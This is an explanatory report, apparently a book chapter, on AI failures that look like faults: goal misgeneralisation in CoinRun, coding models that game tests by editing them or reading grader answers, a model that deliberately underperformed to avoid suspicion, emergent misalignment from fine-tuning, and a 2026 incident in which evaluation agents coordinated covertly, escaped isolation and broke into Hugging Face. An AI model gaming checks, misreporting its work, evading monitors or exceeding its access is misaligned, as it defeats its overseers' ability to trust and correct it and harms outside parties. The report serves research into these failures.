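This case is close to a Byzantine fault in the strict sense, because different observers saw different things. How close depends on what counts as the component. Claude as a whole service gave good answers to some people and bad ones to others at the same time, but a single server for million-token prompts may have given equally bad answers to everyone it served. The compiler bug is the better candidate, because the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next.

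Even so, Claude's users, unlike flight computers, did not need to agree with one another. The inconsistency was a problem for the engineers, who had to find a cause from contradictory reports.

Faults such as a rounding mismatch and a misdirected request made Claude less competent at whatever its users had asked for, but the wrong behaviour was not aimed at any goal.

The copies of each model had the same weights, but not every fault affected every copy. The two TPU faults did not affect customers on Amazon's and Google's cloud services, so running Claude on varied systems limited the damage. This variety did not correct any answers, because only one copy handled each request and nothing compared its output with another's. Asking again in the same conversation was not a reliable check, since the follow-up would probably go to the same misconfigured server.

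## The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin

A neural network can fail even when every calculation is correct and the surrounding software works, because training may have produced a program that does something its developers did not intend. A well-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* introduced to measure how well agents apply what they learned in training to new situations.

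### The game

The player starts at the left end of a level and has to jump over obstacles and avoid monsters to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. Software generates the levels, so memorising a series of moves is of little use.

The agent is a neural network that takes the screen image as input and outputs a probability for each possible move. The network plays many games, and the training algorithm, a form of reinforcement learning, makes a move more probable if that move led to more reward than expected.

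Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random, reachable place. The agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points.

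*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), the first version of the team's paper, called this an objective robustness failure. The usual name is now goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

The failure was possible because two different rules earn the same reward in training:

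| Rule | Reward when the coin is at the end | Reward when the coin is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 10 | 10 |
| Go to the right-hand end | 10 | 10 if the coin happens to be in the way, otherwise 0 |

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation goal-environment ambiguity. The reward cannot determine which rule the agent learns, so the outcome depends on which rule is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues suspect that running right is easier.

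### How often the agent missed the coin

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that switched at random between moving right, up-right and down-right got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way of anything that moves right. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

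A better test is to hide the coin from the agent. Shah, Varma and colleagues did this in their replication for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), and the agents scored almost the same as when the coin was visible. In a similar comparison, Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have weakly influenced some agents.

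The failure became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. If running right misses about 45% of randomly placed coins, as the crude program did, the wrong rule loses only about 0.02 × 0.45, or less than 1%, of the available reward. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, agents found coins anywhere even though the coin's position had varied only within the last fifth of each training level.

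### What the agent's value estimate showed

The agents had two outputs. One, called the actor, chooses the moves. The other, called the critic, estimates the value of the current situation, which is the reward still to come, with later rewards counting slightly less:

value = expected total of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ is the reward for the one after, and so on. γ was 0.999, so a coin that the agent is sure to reach in 100 steps is worth about 9 points instead of 10. During training, the algorithm uses these estimates to judge whether a move turned out better than expected. The finished agent doesn't use them to choose its moves.

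If the critic had learned that coins are valuable, its estimate should be higher when a coin is visible. Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

The researchers then changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. An agent that followed this estimate would have stopped there or come back, but the actor went through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it got there. In effect, the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned the value of the coin. An engineer who used the critic to predict what the agent would do next would have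 been misled.

### Skill and goal can fail separately

Mikulik's *2-D Robustness* (2019) argues that robustness has two dimensions, roughly skill and goal, rather than the one people usually assume, and that a system can lose either in a new situation. A system that loses its skill breaks down and achieves little, while one that keeps its skill but has the wrong goal competently achieves something that nobody wanted.

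In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues illustrate the difference with two examples from the same game. In the first, the agent fails because the researchers changed the contrast of its images, which is a failure of skill. In the second, the agent can see normally and runs past the coin, which they call a "non-random failure, targeted at achieving a goal".

Mikulik argues that making a system more robust can do harm. If the system's goal is wrong, its developers may prefer it to get completely confused in new situations. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that when an agent that plans ahead has the wrong goal, a better model of the world helps it plan more competently towards that goal.

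Shah and colleagues give an example in which skill made the result worse. Another team had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world, in an order that changed from game to game. The agent gained points for a correct sphere and lost points for a wrong one. In training, a second player sometimes visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues replaced this guide with one that always took a wrong order. The agent steered skilfully past the obstacles, followed the bad guide and kept losing points, scoring far below an agent that moved at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. An agent that does nothing useful typically scores 0 or 1 in this game, so losing its skill would have lowered its score less than following the bad guide did.

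The agent also received its latest reward as an input, so it had evidence of its mistake at every wrong sphere. It carried on because it hadn't learned to respond to that evidence.

Skill and goal are hard to measure separately. Readers who commented on Mikulik's post pointed out that any clumsy behaviour can be explained as the perfect pursuit of some odd goal. One reply was that people can use evidence beyond the behaviour itself, for example by retraining the system slightly and seeing what changes. Shah and colleagues build this idea into their definition of goal misgeneralisation, which applies only if the system is capable of the intended task. They count a system as capable if it can learn the task quickly compared with learning it from scratch.

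### Is "goal" just a name for a habit?

A sceptic could say that the CoinRun agent has no goal, only a habit of moving right that people interpret as trying to reach the end. The test with the modified wall supports this view, since the agent didn't stop at the place it was supposedly trying to reach. The crude program is another reason for caution about attributing a goal to the agent, because it collected almost as many coins and has no goal by any standard.

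Langosco and colleagues say that the agent has a goal if describing it that way helps to predict what it does. They don't claim that it represents the goal internally. Shah and colleagues use "goal" in much the same way. The question is therefore whether describing the agent as having a goal helps us predict more of what it does than describing it as having a habit.

Describing the CoinRun agent as having a goal helps only a little in predicting what it will do. "It will get past whatever is in the way and go right" covers new arrangements of pits and monsters, which a fixed series of moves would not, but "habit" is also a fair name for that behavior. A maze is a better test, because every maze needs a different route and no simple habit of movement would lead to the same corner each time. The team also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When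 they moved the cheese, the agent still went to that corner.

The team also proposed a formal test. It compares how well two kinds of explanation account for a path the agent has taken:

p(path, if goal-directed) = sum over goals R of p(path given R) × prior(R)

p(path, if not) = sum over fixed rules d of p(path given d) × prior(d)

The test compares how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing a goal with how probable it would be if it were following a fixed rule, which specifies a move for each thing the agent may have directly in front of it, such as a wall. If the first probability is larger, the agent counts as goal-directed. The researchers tried this on paths in a simple grid. For paths that led reliably to the old location of the goal, the probability that the agent was goal-directed was above 99.9%. For paths that mostly wandered at random, it was about 7%. These answers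 were right, but the researchers had made the paths to fit the categories, and they acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments. They didn't apply the test to CoinRun.

The best evidence that such descriptions predict behaviour is more recent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring in mazes. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some in colours or shapes that the agent had never seen. They gave each object a score s for each agent, on the assumption that

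p(agent chooses A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If A's score is one point higher than B's, for example, the agent should choose A 73% of the time. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73% of cases, they correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often, compared with about 50% for guessing. Training did not require the agents to have consistent preferences between objects they had never seen together.

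Predicting which goal an agent will learn is harder. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young usually found the opposite in their mazes.

Unlike random corruption, the CoinRun agent's failures follow a regular pattern. They occur only when the coin is not at the end of the level, and running the agent again is unlikely to help.

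### A program carried out exactly

The CoinRun agent meets the standard for a loyal general, who only has to carry out the algorithm. Its program is its weights and the instructions for using them, and the computer executes that program exactly.

Suppose four computers run copies of the agent, enough to tolerate one arbitrary fault. They agree on the screen image, compute the same probabilities and use the same random numbers to draw a move. All four vote to run past the coin. If a flipped bit made one copy turn back for the coin, the other three would outvote it.

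If we instead define each copy's job as collecting the coin, all four copies are faulty in the broad Byzantine sense, and the protocol can tolerate only one faulty copy. Voting doesn't help under either definition, because either none of the copies is faulty or all of them are. The fault isn't Byzantine in the strict sense, because everyone who watches the agent sees the same run.

Training the copies separately wouldn't make them independent enough. Langosco and colleagues got the same behaviour from agents with different random starting points, because all the agents trained on the same set of levels.

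The agent's behaviour is therefore wrong only in relation to what its designers meant. It is tempting to add that they never wrote this down, but for CoinRun that goes too far. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the goal was correctly specified, in that the agent received a reward if and only if it collected the coin. Shah and colleagues make the same point by distinguishing what designers wish for, the objective they actually use to build the system, and the objective that best describes what the system does. In CoinRun the first two match, and the third is different. (If the designers' written objective is itself flawed, a system can score well without doing the task, which is a different problem.)

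However, the written reward rule was part of the training software, not the finished agent. It affected the weights only through the levels that the agent played, and the coin was at the end of all of them. The copies that vote compare their moves with one another's, not with the rule. Anyone who still has the rule can apply it to a new level and see that the agent has failed, which is how the researchers knew.

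Outside a game, there may be no such rule to apply. Suppose developers train the hospital robot in wards where the medicine cabinet is always at the far end of the corridor, and a person confirms each correct delivery without error. The robot then moves to a ward where the cabinet is halfway along the corridor and nobody checks the deliveries, and it drives to the far end. The developers knew what they wanted, but they didn't write it down in a form that a program could use to check the robot's behavior in the new ward.

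### Can a monitor notice in time?

The CoinRun agent doesn't stop or report a problem, but its uncertainty might reveal the failure. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let the agent hand over control to an expert, a second agent they had trained on levels with the coin in random places. They tried five measures of uncertainty, such as whether the most probable move had an unusually low probability.

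All five improved the score, but the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself. Asking equally often but at random moments worked much better than any of the five, probably because some of those moments came early in the level. A program that looked for unusual images or activations did at best about as well as asking at random.

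To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. The one that received the screen image called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's activations. It called the expert 6.1% of the time when a coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, and it seemed to respond to ledges instead of coins. The researchers concluded that the agent's activations didn't represent the coin at all. If so, no monitor that reads only those activations can detect that the coin is in an unusual place.

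Later work has not found a general solution. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) used 19 environments to compare 23 methods for deciding when to hand over to an expert. No method was consistently best, and all fell substantially short of the best possible result.

Another option is to read the agent's program before using it. This is impractical for a network with millions of weights, but *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose program is a decision tree, a readable series of yes-or-no questions. In training, the agent always had to reach the top right corner and avoid lava that never moved. The tree showed that the agent hadn't learned the general task, and in tests it got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. This looks more like a failure of skill than the pursuit of a wrong goal. A person still had to know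 the intended task to see what was missing from the tree.

Redundancy can help if the copies differ in the right way. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several solutions that all fit the training data and asking a person when they disagree. Armstrong and colleagues did something similar with a proprietary method from their company, Aligned AI. After exploring 50 test levels without any rewards, it produced two candidate goals, reaching the coin and going right. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After another 100,000 steps of training towards the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%. The standard agent had trained for 200 million steps, so this improvement took relatively little extra training, which suggests that the agent already had much of the skill it needed.

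### Finding the levels that matter

Developers can also try to prevent the failure during training by including levels where the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues show in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) why a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels separates the two goals. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly still gets the best possible score on all the other levels, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. In practice, training stops once the average score is within some ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop while the agent still pursues the wrong goal.

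Experiments with a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze gave different thresholds. In one maze, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was similar in a maze with keys and chests. In the third, the cheese was usually on a dish, and separating the two in 1% of the levels was enough to prevent the wrong goal. The 2% that worked for CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

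Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret:

regret = best possible score in the level − the agent's score

An agent that runs to an empty corner has high regret in any level where the cheese is somewhere else. A second program, the adversary, searches for high-regret levels and trains the agent on them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training gets within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the agent scores within ε of the best possible on any mix of the allowed levels.

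In the first maze, every version of the method worked when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese elsewhere, but practical versions failed when such levels were too rare for the adversary to find. In the game with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible score badly. The method also assumes that the reward is right in the unusual levels the adversary finds, which designers may have given little thought to.

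## Models trained to pass the test instead of doing the task

The CoinRun agent ran past the coin even though its reward was correct. In other cases the score is the problem, as with the hospital robot that earned points for logging deliveries. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task.

Language models that write software have many opportunities to pass the test without doing the task, because developers often score their code automatically by running unit tests. Code that passes the tests through a trick gets the same reward as code that solves the problem, so reinforcement learning encourages both.

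### Cheating in METR's evaluations

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by the independent AI evaluator METR, describes several such tricks by OpenAI's o3. One task was to write a fast program for a calculation on a GPU. The scoring software had already computed the correct answer for comparison, so o3's program found that answer in the running software and returned it. The program also disabled a function that the timer relied on, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. On another task, o3 redefined the equality operator so that any comparison with the correct answer showed a match.

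An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large collection of software tasks, but in every run on one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. METR suspects that RE-Bench prompted more cheating because the model could read the whole scoring program.

Older examples of reward hacking looked like ignorance, since a program that plays a boat-racing game has no idea what a race is. That explanation doesn't fit o3. When the evaluators asked it ten times whether its plan for the GPU task matched the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. They also tried adding instructions to another task, with 20 runs for each wording:

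| Added to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The table shows that none of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating. It doesn't show that the first one made the cheating worse, because with 20 runs, chance alone typically moves a figure of 80% by about 9 points.

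### Tests that contradict the task

Proving that a model cheated can be hard, because a short, strange program may be a clever solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making honest success impossible. It takes problems from two existing benchmarks and uses a language model to alter the tests so that they contradict the written task. In one problem, the task is to write a function that counts certain integers between 10 and 20. The correct count is 2, but the altered test requires 3.

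The researchers instructed the models to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A correct program fails the altered test, so a program that passes must have broken the rules. For the harder benchmark, made up of bugs in real software projects, the researchers also discarded any altered test that the original solution passed.

When one expected value in the tests was wrong, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of these real-world bugs but only 2.9% of the shorter, self-contained puzzles. In a second version, the tests contradicted each other, for instance by requiring the same input to give both 4 and 5. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the bugs in that version, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%.

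The Claude models mostly edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. Some of their programs detected the exact test and returned the expected value. Others counted how many times the test had called them so they could give a different answer the second time.

The wording of the prompt sometimes made a large difference here, unlike the extra instructions in METR's experiment. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under loose instructions to 1% under the strictest, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. On the real-world bugs, GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time under strict instructions, but an option to hand the problem to a human reduced its rate to 9%. The same option reduced o3's rate to 12% but had much less effect on Opus 4.1. Much of the OpenAI models' cheating therefore depended on the lack of any other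 way to finish.

Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable problems. Making the tests read-only preserved performance on those problems and stopped the models from editing the tests, but not from cheating in other ways. In the self-checking hardware described earlier, a faulty processor can't rewrite the comparator that checks it, whereas a coding agent with write access to its tests can change them, so passing them is weak evidence that its work is correct.

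### More recent rates

Rogero (2026) collects later figures in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. In February and March 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its runs on tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. In June, the software company Cursor used a model to review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a benchmark of software bugs. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as cases where Opus had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. The same month, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup.

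These percentages come from tasks that invite cheating, and they measure different things. Severe cases are rarer in ordinary use. The research organisation Transluce searched real coding sessions for cases where models lied about their success or weakened the checks on their work. Rogero reports that nearly 2% of the transcripts contained severe cases.

Studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except among GPT models, while Zhong and colleagues found the same pattern except among Claude models. On a third benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less. The methods of cheating have become more elaborate, though, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, apparently to cheat on a test.

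People can often catch the cheating if they look for it. *EvilGenie* (2025) found explicit reward hacking by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A language model that read the agents' work was very good at spotting the unambiguous cases, and adding hidden tests helped only slightly. Such judges do worse on complicated code. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, they caught 86–89% of the cheating on short puzzles but only 42–65% on the real-world bugs.

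### Injecting a fault through the training data

The bit-flip experiments injected a fault by changing a number in the hardware. Researchers can also inject a fault through the training data. They train a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then test it on something else.

In an experiment later published in *Nature*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. In each example, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole and did not mention it. The researchers then asked the model about unrelated subjects. Most of its answers were ordinary, but some were harmful, including dangerous advice and statements that AI should rule over humans.

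The control groups narrow down the cause. A model trained on secure code didn't develop the problem, so practice at coding didn't cause it. A model trained to comply with harmful requests complied with them more, but didn't show the same general hostility. A third model was trained on the same insecure code, but in examples where the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, and it remained largely well behaved. The change therefore depended not only on the insecure code but on whether writing it betrayed the user, which suggests that the model had learned something about how to treat people as well as how to write code.

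In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models' activations before and after narrow fine-tuning of this kind. The activations changed in similar ways on the training prompts and on the unrelated test prompts. The researchers also tried different learning schedules, but none produced a model that learned the narrow task equally well without the broader harm.

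Developers are unlikely to deliberately train an assistant on insecure code, but they may accidentally reward cheating. Anthropic studied this in November 2025 with models that learned to reward hack in realistic training. According to Rogero's summary, learning to cheat drastically increased other misconduct, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback stopped the misconduct in casual chats but not in more complex tasks.

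One remedy in that study resembles the control group with the security class. The developers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a method known as inoculation prompting. The model could then cheat without disobeying anyone, and the broader misconduct was greatly reduced. Nobody fully understands why this works, and Anthropic recommends it only as one defence among several.

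### Teaching a model what its grader wants

A model that does what its grader rewards looks just like one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards the right thing. To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gave models false beliefs about the grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that such beliefs change its behaviour. The procedure was as follows:

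1. Take two copies of the same model.
2. Fine-tune one on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers one option, and the users or the developer prefer the opposite.
3. Fine-tune the other copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each chooses the first option.

In most of the tests, the options were harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents described only what each party preferred, not how any AI system behaved, so the models had no behaviour to copy. The parties' preferences had to conflict because a model may reasonably assume that users want whatever the grader rewards. In early trials with only one party's preferences, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that fictional EU law required because it reasoned that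 the leadership would support the law.

The researchers tested versions of o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader on average. Their preferences between other parties changed comparatively little.

They also tested a higher-stakes choice, in which the model could complete a coding task only by breaking its promise to be honest.

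| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when they said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference between the two copies is more informative than either percentage. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its normal rate, probably because they made the model pay more attention to honesty in general.

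Training a model to cheat also makes it more responsive to the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested two versions of gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model: the normal one and one that others had trained to reward hack. On average, the normal model shifted 33 percentage points towards the grader's preference, while the one trained to cheat shifted 86.

### How training spreads a trait

Biologists describe how natural selection spreads a trait through a population, and several groups have adapted their equations to reinforcement learning. Suppose that a share p of a model's attempts has some trait, and that these attempts score Δ higher than the rest on average. In a simple version of the theory, each training step changes p by

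c × p × (1 − p) × Δ

where c depends on the training method. If 20% of the attempts have the trait and score 0.1 higher, the change is c × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.016c. If no attempt has the trait, p is zero and training has nothing to reinforce.

The equation holds even if the reward doesn't depend on the trait. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a small simulated model whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. Traits became more common if they tended to accompany good actions and rarer if they tended to accompany bad ones. Cheating can spread in the same way, along with any habits of thought that make successful cheating more likely.

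Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post based on a toy model, hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. At first, about 99% of a model's attempts are honest. In 1%, it uses a trick that works only in the current environment, and in 0.01% it works out what the grader checks and aims for that. Both kinds of cheating score higher than honest work, so each becomes 1% more common relative to honest work with every step in which it pays off. After 1,000 steps, the shares are:

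| Strategy | All 1,000 steps in one environment | 100 steps in each of ten environments |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.5% | 32% |
| Trick for one environment | 98.5% | 0.9% |
| Aiming for what the grader checks | 1.0% | 67% |

With one environment, the model learns the trick because it starts out more common than the general strategy. With ten, training reinforces each trick on only a tenth of the steps but reinforces the general strategy on all of them. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

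But honest work is also a strategy that applies everywhere. It loses in the example only because every grader can be fooled. If no grader could be fooled, aiming for what the grader checks would have no advantage or disadvantage, so training would leave it at 0.01%. More variety is therefore a poor remedy for reward-seeking, although it did help the CoinRun agent, whose wrong rule lost points whenever the coin moved.

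### Why a bad lesson does more than a flipped bit

A flipped bit and a small set of bad examples are both small causes, but they change the network differently. For small changes δ₁, δ₂ and so on to the weights, the log-probability of a given output changes by about

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + g₃δ₃ + …

where each g is the rate at which the log-probability rises with that weight. If the changes are random, some terms are positive and others negative, and they mostly cancel. Training chooses the sign of every change so that the terms add up. With a million weights that matter equally, a million small changes in the right directions have about 1,000 times the effect of a million random ones of the same size, because random signs typically leave a total of only √1,000,000 = 1,000 terms.

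A single flipped bit changes one weight. A small change rarely matters, and an enormous one usually produces nonsense. A flipped bit is very unlikely to make a model cheat skillfully on a test, because the model would have to read the code, find the scoring program and write something that passes without doing the task. Training can produce such cheating because it can build on abilities the model already has and redirect them.

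Some evidence for such organised changes comes from the models' internal representations. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished environments that were easy to cheat in from those that were not, and that this distinction grew during training. When Anthropic altered the model's activations to work against its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

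The model can also hide what it did, which random corruption does only by accident. In another case that Højmark and colleagues take from Anthropic, a version of Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the right answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution. It reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Checking for implausibly good results, one of the methods METR used on o3, would be less likely to catch this.

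A bad lesson is also harder to repair than a flipped bit, which an operator can find by comparing the weights with a clean copy. Training changes millions of weights, and restoring an older copy discards the good changes along with the bad. Removing the suspect examples and training again may not work. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits in Google's Gemini, including a readiness to blackmail in a contrived test. Gemini had learned from example answers written by an older model. Having a different model write the answers for small sets of prompts removed the blackmail, but leaving those prompts out did not.

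Every copy of the finished model contains the same lesson, so copies that check one another's code may all accept the same trick.

### Partial, uneven and sometimes reversible

These findings do not show that every trained model cheats consistently. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current models as "still somewhat incoherent", though increasingly similar to the pursuit of high scores. In the experiments on narrow fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues found that the harm varied from question to question. The model's activations before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would bring out the harm, so the outcome depends on the original model as well as on the bad examples.

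Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment by Højmark and colleagues on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the findings on o3, but it counts against assuming that they apply to all models.

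Developers can also reverse some of the damage by changing what they reward. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a selection equation like the one above, with its learning constant fitted to a single training run. Across 318 runs, predicted and actual gains in each part of the reward correlated well (r = 0.79), and the equation also predicted how far a changed reward would suppress misbehaviour. Changing the reward works only for misbehaviour that the new reward can detect. Punishing the model whenever a monitor detects cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor does not detect. METR therefore prefers to use the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring program and then fix them.

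A model can also seem fixed when it is not. Qureshi describes experiments in which various fixes made models seem almost entirely well behaved in ordinary tests, but the misconduct often returned when a prompt resembled the training that had caused it. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on a mix of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes, and it behaved normally unless a prompt mentioned the sea, even in an unrelated context.

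A tester and a sailor could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model. This is close to a Byzantine fault in the strict sense, except that the two would have given the model different prompts. With the same prompt and sampling off, they would get the same answer. Users who compared answers would not find the fault unless one of them had mentioned the sea in a prompt.

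## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hundreds of agents, most of them copies of one model, took part over several days. They were trying to get a high score on their test, and nobody had told them to attack the company.

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. Some of the tasks may have no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

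About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but many of them found a way to exchange messages, and some got out of their test environment and onto the internet.

### Who noticed, and when

The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

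| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first known note for other agents |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using such notes and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an improvised message board; they decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity brings down an internal service; OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the board, and resumes testing |
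| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity with the break-in and informs Hugging Face |
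| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. The agents were inside its systems for about two and a half days, according to the corrected figures in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the agents got in. The case therefore resembles a gray failure.

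OpenAI had earlier warnings, but the leaders responsible for security did not see their significance. It also had a monitor that reads models' written reasoning, but was not running it on these evaluations. OpenAI says the monitor's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. However, such monitors may become less useful. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's tests of its later model Astra showed a substantial decline in how much the written reasoning can reveal about misbehaviour.

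### Cheating that gained nothing

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examine about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

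Within hours of setting up the board, agents worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. Submitting these flags would have earned a perfect score, but agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version made no such check. The agents spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected, and this search led to the attack on Hugging Face, which did not improve their scores.

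OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think most of them mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 gave this as a reason and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts. These figures are rough, because a language model classified the reasons and the investigators had no time to check the results carefully.

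The agents carried out the attack with considerable skill to get a high score. They were wrong about what would earn one, but a random fault would not have produced days of coordinated work towards that goal.

### Copies that worked together

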